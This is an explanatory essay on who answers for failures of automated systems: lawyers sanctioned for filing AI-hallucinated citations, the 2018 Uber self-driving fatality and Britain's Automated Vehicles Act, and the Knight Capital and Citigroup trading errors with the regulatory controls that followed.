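In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes that the signing lawyer remains responsible even if a specialist legal research tool supplied the citation. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of cases.

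The first well-known failure was *Mata v Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer researched it with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the two men had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court. He attached one of the invented rulings to his decision as a warning. The two main American legal databases soon imported its text, with links, and removed it within days.

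In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled on two similar cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst offenders could face contempt proceedings. It also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to prevent such filings, and said it would ask in future cases whether they had. Like the British rules for banks, this makes senior people answerable for how their junior colleagues work.

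Seniority and training do not guarantee that a lawyer will check AI output. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had written an AI policy and trained over 200 of its staff. He filed a document with quotations that did not appear in the rulings he cited. When someone pointed this out, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his claims about the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not punish the firm.

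In November 2026 a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service turned out to have cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes the *Guardian* as saying it understands the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. A habit of opening every case would have helped her, but a policy on chatbots might not have, since she may not have thought of a web search as using AI.

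On 4 December 2026, the Supreme Court of Nebraska referred a lawyer for possible discipline over a criminal appeal that cited two fictitious cases. She denied using AI to write the passage and couldn't explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not settle that question but referred her because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

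### How the penalties have changed

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings about material that AI invented. His entries and Vaquill AI's review of court orders show how penalties for American lawyers have changed.

| Case | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
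| *Couvrette v Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Payne v State*, Georgia | May 2026 | Six-month ban from appearing before the state's supreme court |
| *Lnu v Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | Six-month ban from practising in that court, plus $2,500 for each lawyer |

The harshest penalties have become much harsher, and judges have begun to impose new kinds. An Alabama lawyer had to pay $17,200 and was restricted in making further filings. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI in their arguments. The Georgia case also shows how far an invented citation can get in the courts. It involved a prosecutor and a trial judge, and the state's supreme court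 threw out the trial court's order.

Typical penalties have not followed the same trend. By 12 October 2026, Vaquill AI had counted 587 American entries that involved lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 that recorded a payment, the median was $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay when the problem was new.

Courts are also more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction in *Fletcher* if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In the Oregon case, by contrast, someone had deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, and the judge called this a cover-up. Leniency for honesty is sensible because it gets errors corrected quickly, but it also reduces the penalty for carelessness.

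The typical payment is a weak financial deterrent. Suppose checking a document's citations takes a lawyer two hours that she could otherwise bill at $300 each. The $600 she saves by not checking outweighs the risk of a $3,000 payment unless her chance of being caught with a fake is at least 20 per cent. Few lawyers can expect a risk that high. If punishment does deter them, it is probably by threatening their licence and reputation, since a client can find the ruling with a simple search.

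Some courts have tried to strengthen the signature requirement. In May 2026 Florida's supreme court changed its rules so that filings must include a statement verifying that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certificate for AI but decided against it. A lawyer who signs a filing without reading it can also sign a second statement unread, though a specific promise makes it harder for her to claim later that she misunderstood her duty.

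### What the rising count says about deterrence

*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but American entries involving lawyers also rose, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

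Other countries show a similar rise on a smaller scale. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged fictitious citations in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April, according to National Magazine (2026), which argues that every response so far has targeted the people involved and none has slowed the increase. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classes 18 per cent of its hundred entries as involving lawyers or their firms and 64 per cent as involving people without a lawyer. The entries include suspected and disputed cases.

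Punishment does not stop every lawyer from filing unchecked work, since hundreds did so after *Mata* became notorious. But these figures don't show that punishment has failed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. AI use has clearly grown. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96 per cent of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

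The case counts alone don't show whether the rate of detected failures rose or fell between 2025 and 2026, because the rate depends on how many AI-assisted documents American lawyers filed. If they filed 50,000 in 2025 and 200,000 in 2026, the 207 and 361 cases would mean that the rate fell from about four in a thousand to fewer than two. If they filed 50,000 in both years, the rate would have risen to about seven in a thousand.

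Detection has probably improved as well. After *Mata*, opposing lawyers had a good reason to check each other's citations, and automated checkers now make this easy. More checking would raise the count even if lawyers had become no more careless. The UNC Law Library also points out that the only visible cases are those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids part of the problem. Both groups use many of the same chatbots, but people who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 show judges mostly giving them warnings. If the harsher penalties for lawyers deterred them, their share of the cases should fall. Lawyers accounted for about 40 per cent of the American total in early June 2026 and 39 per cent in October. These figures show no sign of deterrence, but lawyers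 may have taken up AI faster than the public over those months, which would hide any effect.

The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert's article appeared in late November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. If he is right about the cause, we can learn as little about deterrence from the fall as from the earlier rise.

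Part of the fall may also be temporary. The database grew by about 1,620 decisions between the end of 2025 and late November 2026, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The difference suggests that Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions late, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

Better models could also leave lawyers with errors that are harder to catch. A lawyer can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but if the case is real and the quotation is false, as in those cited by the chair of the AI subcommittee, the lawyer has to read the ruling to find the mistake.

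Courts could measure deterrence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year, whether or not an opponent had complained. Florida, with its new rule, would be a good place to try this. If false citations became rarer there than in a neighbouring state without such a rule, while lawyers in both states used the same AI tools, the promise to verify would be the most likely reason.

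## Self-driving cars: from the safety driver to the company's nominated individual

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only two seconds to notice a mistake, whereas a lawyer usually has days to check a citation. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Britain has since passed a law that would make a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government could also require the company to nominate an individual responsible for the information it gives the regulator.

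### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez was its safety driver, the employee who watches the road and takes over if the software fails.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

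| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
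| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Facing the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and she died at the scene. The software had tracked her almost the whole way across, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its design also made no allowance for jaywalkers.

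Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console. At one point she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). On either account, she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

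### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

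Uber's software could brake, but its designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software detected an emergency, it therefore waited one second for the danger to pass or the safety driver to act, without alerting her. After that, it braked hard only if doing so would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

By a rough calculation, the hardest braking the software allowed would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if the car had applied it in full as soon as the software recognised the emergency. (Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the software as designed would have achieved much less.)

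About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. This let it run more cars, but left one person to watch the road and log unusual events on the tablet. Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

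Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. That executive would have been an obvious person to name as accountable for the tests, but Arizona didn't require Uber to name anyone, or even to apply for permission to test.

### One conviction

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why. She sent the case back for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

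Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash had been a matter of "not if but when" with no second employee in the car.

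The Vasquez case is a hard test of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment, and she had a clear view of a lit road. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who were struggling to understand a failing aircraft, she only had to look up. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm a fifth of a second before impact, but her job was to watch the road whether or not an alarm sounded.

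However, Uber had arranged the car so that only Vasquez could prevent the crash, and had given her a prolonged monitoring task, which people do badly. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Choosing to stream a show is much more serious than letting attention drift, but Uber already knew that some of its safety drivers used their phones, and it checked too rarely to find out how many.

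Vasquez deserved to answer for her own conduct, but she also took blame that belonged partly to other people. The managers who removed the second employee never had to explain themselves in a criminal court. The NTSB does not assign blame, but its report may have encouraged others to do so, because it listed Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" and Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

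### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant supervision. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

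In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports Tesla's total as $243 million.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, when business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But McGee's 67 per cent share of the fault doesn't rule out punishing Tesla for its smaller part in the crash, so the appeal court will have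 to judge Tesla's own conduct.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. This argument is more serious, because a manufacturer needs to know in advance what the law requires. But drivers who stop paying attention are a well-known problem. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

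If the verdict stands, manufacturers will have a strong financial reason to plan for drivers like McGee. But the verdict does not require any particular person at Tesla to explain Autopilot's design or face a sanction for it.

### Britain makes a company answer for the driving

The first test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a car needs a human to watch the road. If it does, the car does not count as self-driving and the human remains the driver, with all the usual liabilities. Neither Uber's test car nor a Tesla whose driver has to supervise Autopilot would have qualified as self-driving, so the Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee.

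A car that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching can receive official authorisation. The authorisation may cover only certain places or conditions, such as motorways in daylight. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is listed in a public register. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) describes this entity as legally responsible for how the car drives. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and will usually be a company.

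If the car does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, such as running a red light, the transport secretary can order the company to fix the problem, compensate people or pay a penalty. The government can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, which would probably worry a manufacturer more than a fine for a single offence.

The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. She must be in a position to take control, but she commits no offence if the car speeds or hits someone. This immunity covers only the way the car drives. She can still be prosecuted for being drunk, or for switching on the self-driving feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with ice over its sensors. She also remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she walks away from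 it.

Some vehicles will need no user-in-charge, such as a shuttle bus that drives itself round an airport. The Act allows the government to license operators for these journeys, and a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. If the shuttle stops across a junction, its passengers have no duty to move it. Using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed operator overseeing it would be a crime, and the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment if the vehicle killed someone. A man who set his car to drive itself on the motorway and slept in the back seat could be committing this offence.

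### When the car asks for help

A car that can drive itself for only part of a journey returns control by issuing a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take over before a set period ends. The Act does not fix the length of that period, but it requires the government to make rules that give her enough time to prepare and take control, and that require the car to keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. The car must alert her again when the period ends, and deal safely with the situation if she still hasn't responded.

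Her immunity normally ends when the period does. Having this period is a great improvement on what happened in Tempe, where the software effectively left the emergency to Vasquez 1.2 seconds before impact and didn't alert her for another second. But much depends on the rules the government writes. A woman who has been reading a novel for an hour has to look up, work out where she is and spot the hazard before she can safely steer, and a period long enough for an alert driver on an empty road may be too short for her.

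### The individual who answers for the information

The Act allows the government to make regulations requiring each self-driving company and each licensed operator to nominate an individual who will be responsible for the information it gives the transport secretary. The individual must consent to the nomination. The role will exist only if the government makes these regulations.

A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading information that matters to safety, or withholds safety information it must provide. The nominated individual for that information commits the same offence unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

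The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. This more serious offence applies to anyone who has committed the basic one, so it appears to cover the nominated individual too.

Other senior managers at the company are liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, which roughly means that they knew about it and let it happen. The nominated individual can be guilty even if she didn't know that the information was false. Unlike a senior manager at a bank, she has to prove that she was diligent, even if the company can prove its own diligence.

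An engineer may know that the software misses some pedestrians, while the compliance officer who signs the safety file does not. If ignorance were a complete defence, she would be safer not asking. The Act instead gives her a strong motive to find the engineer and read the test results before she signs.

The Act exposes the nominated individual to prison without requiring the company to give her any authority over its engineers. A junior compliance officer could become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she couldn't prevent, if her employer nominates her and then keeps the test results from her. She can best protect herself by refusing consent until she has access to them, though not every employee is in a position to refuse. The government could solve this by requiring companies to nominate someone senior. The human overseer under the EU's AI Act has the reverse problem, because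 she must be given authority but doesn't face prison.

The nominated individual's role is also narrower than it sounds, because she answers for the information the company gives the regulator, not for the driving. If Uber had tested under such a system and had told the regulator that its software handled people crossing away from crosswalks well, she could have faced prison after Herzberg's death. She would have committed no offence if the company had admitted the weakness, however dangerous the car was. The regulator would then have had to decide whether to allow the car on the road, and could have been asked to justify that decision later.

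### Still waiting to start

As of 12 June 2026, the Act's provisions on authorisation, immunity and nominated individuals were not in force. A few smaller changes took effect in January, including one that extends an older offence of tampering with vehicles to cover the software that drives them.

The government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The statement was still a draft in September, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). No court has therefore tested the immunity or the nominated individual's duties.

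### A closed lane, four seconds after the warning

A hypothetical crash shows the difference between the two approaches. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 60 mph while the woman in the driver's seat reads a novel. The car signals her to take over within ten seconds (an assumed figure, since the Act doesn't set one). Four seconds and about 107 metres later, before she has looked up, the car fails to leave a lane closed for roadworks and seriously injures a worker.

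If she is a safety driver like Vasquez, the request makes little difference, because she should have been watching all along. A prosecutor would ask when an attentive driver would have seen the signs and cones, and would use her novel as evidence that she wasn't watching. Her lawyer could raise the company's failings in the hope of a lighter sentence. A civil jury like the one in the Tesla case could assign the company part of the fault, but that would not undo her conviction.

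If she is a user-in-charge under the British Act, she has committed no driving offence. She had six seconds left, during which the car was supposed to drive safely and legally. The company would have to answer to the regulator for the missed lane closure, and a separate 2018 law makes insurers responsible for compensating the worker.

The result is less certain if she grabs the wheel after three seconds. She is then driving when the car hits the worker, and she keeps her immunity only if the crash resulted from what the car did earlier and she drove as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. With one second to act, she would probably meet that standard, but trying to help still leaves her in a slightly weaker legal position than if she had carried on reading.

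If she ignores the request and the crash happens after 12 seconds, her immunity has normally ended. But she keeps it if the offence happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response. So if the rules required the car to slow down and stop, and it drove on into the roadworks instead, the company would still be accountable for the crash.

The nominated individual is not liable for the crash itself in any of these versions. She could be liable if the company had told the regulator that the car reliably recognised closed lanes when its own tests showed it missed one in fifty. Investigators would then ask what she had done to check the claim.

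Timing could decide whether the woman with the novel is convicted. To rely on her immunity, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the ten seconds had not run out. The best evidence will probably be the car's log, which the company may hold. The Act lets the government require companies to share data, and it mentions public authorities and insurers as possible recipients, but not the person in the driver's seat.

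## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the chief executive's certificate

Nobody can approve trading software's decisions one by one, because it may complete more than a thousand trades in the time it takes to read about one. Regulators have therefore required trading firms to set automatic limits and to name people who are accountable for the software. When a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $460 million in August 2012, the firm already had a compliance certificate signed by its chief executive.

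### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took customers' orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, published its account of what went wrong as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

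SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring that check.

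Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg with no working counter. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

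Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let Power Peg run on those as well. They had the power to change the system but did not yet understand the fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have required much less understanding, and the SEC found that Knight should have given them clear guidance on when to do it. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

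Senior staff had noticed at the opening that huge positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's final positions were more than 3,000 times that limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

### Limits that the broker controls

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. Brokers were increasingly letting customers trade electronically under the brokers' own identifiers, and the SEC was concerned that some brokers did not control the risks properly (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

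The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through it can't set its own limits. The broker may delegate certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but the broker keeps overall responsibility.

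Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, and these correctly let through 212 ordinary customer orders. Knight had no adequate control for comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in what it described as its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3 per cent of the $460 million the fault had already cost the firm. If the risk of losing that much had not made Knight careful, the fine was unlikely to, which is one reason to hold an individual accountable as well.

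### What the chief executive signed

The Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with it and that the firm has reviewed them. In March 2012, about five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule.

The SEC ruled the certificate defective because it covered only the firm's processes, and a firm can review its controls regularly and still have controls that do not comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. The chief executive had not noticed it and believed he was certifying that the controls complied.

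Correct wording would not have helped much, since the controls did not comply. More worryingly, the chief executive had plenty of support for what he signed. He had received a report with certifications from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight was following the rule. But the reviews behind the report had never covered whether Knight needed controls in case SMARS malfunctioned. In its initial assessment, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. All nine people therefore signed in good faith, but the eight employees' certifications gave the chief executive no information about the risk of a malfunction.

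The chief executive could have asked, without reading any code, which control would stop SMARS if it sent too many orders. The firm already had a reason to ask, because in October 2011 one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

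The order against Knight did not penalise its chief executive. The SEC (2016) says it first charged a chief executive over this certificate in December 2016. He was Paul Davis, 89, who ran the Utah broker Wilson-Davis and owned 35 per cent of it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016) found that he had signed three yearly certificates without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for it. His certificates also referred to "processes". An assistant to the head trader had signed a checklist covering the controls without testing them. Davis settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $25,000.

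Knight's chief executive had at least received a report, while Davis had not made reasonable inquiries about his firm's review. The case against Davis did not depend on a disaster like Knight's. Requiring a certificate lets a regulator penalise someone for signing in ignorance before that ignorance causes a large loss. Signing in ignorance is also easier to prove than a failure to take "reasonable steps", the British test for senior managers. However, Davis's $25,000 penalty was small for three years of signing without making reasonable inquiries.

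The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, now asks firms how they use tests of their controls to support the certificate, according to its *Market Access Rule*. A chief executive has a much better basis for signing after seeing a test in which the controls blocked a large number of duplicate orders than after seeing eight colleagues' signatures.

### Registering the designers

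American regulators also hold accountable some of the people a chief executive relies on to understand the software. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* announced a registration requirement that took effect on 30 January 2017. It covers anyone at a brokerage who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and anyone who supervises that work day-to-day. They must pass the Series 57 examination and register as securities traders, according to the National Law Review's *FINRA Releases Notice Regarding the SEC’s Approval of Algorithmic Trading Developer Registration* (2016).

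This partly closes the gap between those who answer to the regulator and those who understand the algorithm. The regulator can identify and discipline a developer who knows exactly how an algorithm works, and she can't easily claim that the trading rules were somebody else's concern.

Series 57 is an examination for traders, so passing it doesn't show that someone can write safe software. The technician who missed Knight's eighth server would probably not have had to register, because copying finished code is neither designing nor significantly modifying a strategy.

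Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain has kept, requires a designated person to authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. At Knight, someone in that job would have had a good reason to ask whether all eight servers had the new code.

### Cancelling every order

Article 12 of the same European regulation requires a firm to have a stop control, or "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue to which it is connected. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considers the stop control essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected (ESMA (2017)).

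The duty to trace orders matters as much as the ability to cancel them. Knight's staff could not quickly work out where its unwanted positions came from, because the account that held them mixed trades from several sources. If each order had been labelled with its source, they might have traced the trades to SMARS within minutes.

Someone at Knight would have had to stop SMARS as well as cancel its orders, because cancelling removes only orders that have not yet traded and SMARS kept sending new ones. That person would have had to be willing to act, even though disconnecting a major broker in the first minutes of trading lets down its customers and she would have to explain herself if the alarm turned out to be false. A firm can make the decision easier by setting out beforehand what justifies a stop and promising not to punish anyone who stops trading on those grounds.

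### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nobody at Knight had a chance to approve the faulty orders, whereas a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm missed several chances to stop a mistaken trade before it reached the market.

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. They typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket worth $444 billion.

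The trader checked the total. But a data feed was unavailable, so the software used a default price of minus one, and the field the trader looked at showed minus 58 million. According to the FCA, this was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA found that 65 of the warnings concerned "hard" blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest concerned "soft" blocks, and the trader overrode all of them at once without scrolling. A final box showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

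Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of the trade.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system does not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspends others after they start trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

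Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, about 14 minutes after sending the order. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the start. Citigroup lost $48 million, and would probably have lost far more if the trading algorithm had not been spreading the order over the whole day.

The people assigned to monitor trading did worse than the trader, who discovered the mistake. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

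The FCA said a limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following a trade through all of them. A test of the whole route with the data feed switched off might have revealed the false total.

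In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. A week later the German regulator fined a related company €12,975,000 for lacking effective trading limits (BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024)). In their notices, the two British regulators penalised the firm and not the trader. This seems right, even though the trader ignored a figure of $196 billion, because the PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. The trader could have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the regulators put most of the blame on the missing limit and a warning box that was too easy to dismiss.

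### European guidance in 2026

The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted European regulators to review trading controls in 2024. ESMA used the results in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. The briefing is not binding, but it sets out what national regulators should expect of firms.

Several of its recommendations address faults like those at Knight and Citigroup. Traders should not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting an order into smaller ones. Soft blocks should take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the details of the order, though this might not have prevented the Citigroup error, since the trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong box again. Firms should limit the combined size of child orders as well as the size of each one. Knight's child orders could each look harmless, and the problem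 was visible only in their total.

ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an AI model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested, and it says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. National regulators should check whether a firm's yearly self-assessment takes account of its use of AI. Senior management must approve that assessment where applicable.

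As in Britain, a firm stays responsible for software it buys, so its contract should allow it to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The law firm Macfarlanes adds in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that firms are expected to consider the particular risks of trading signals from generative AI and reinforcement learning when they set their limits.

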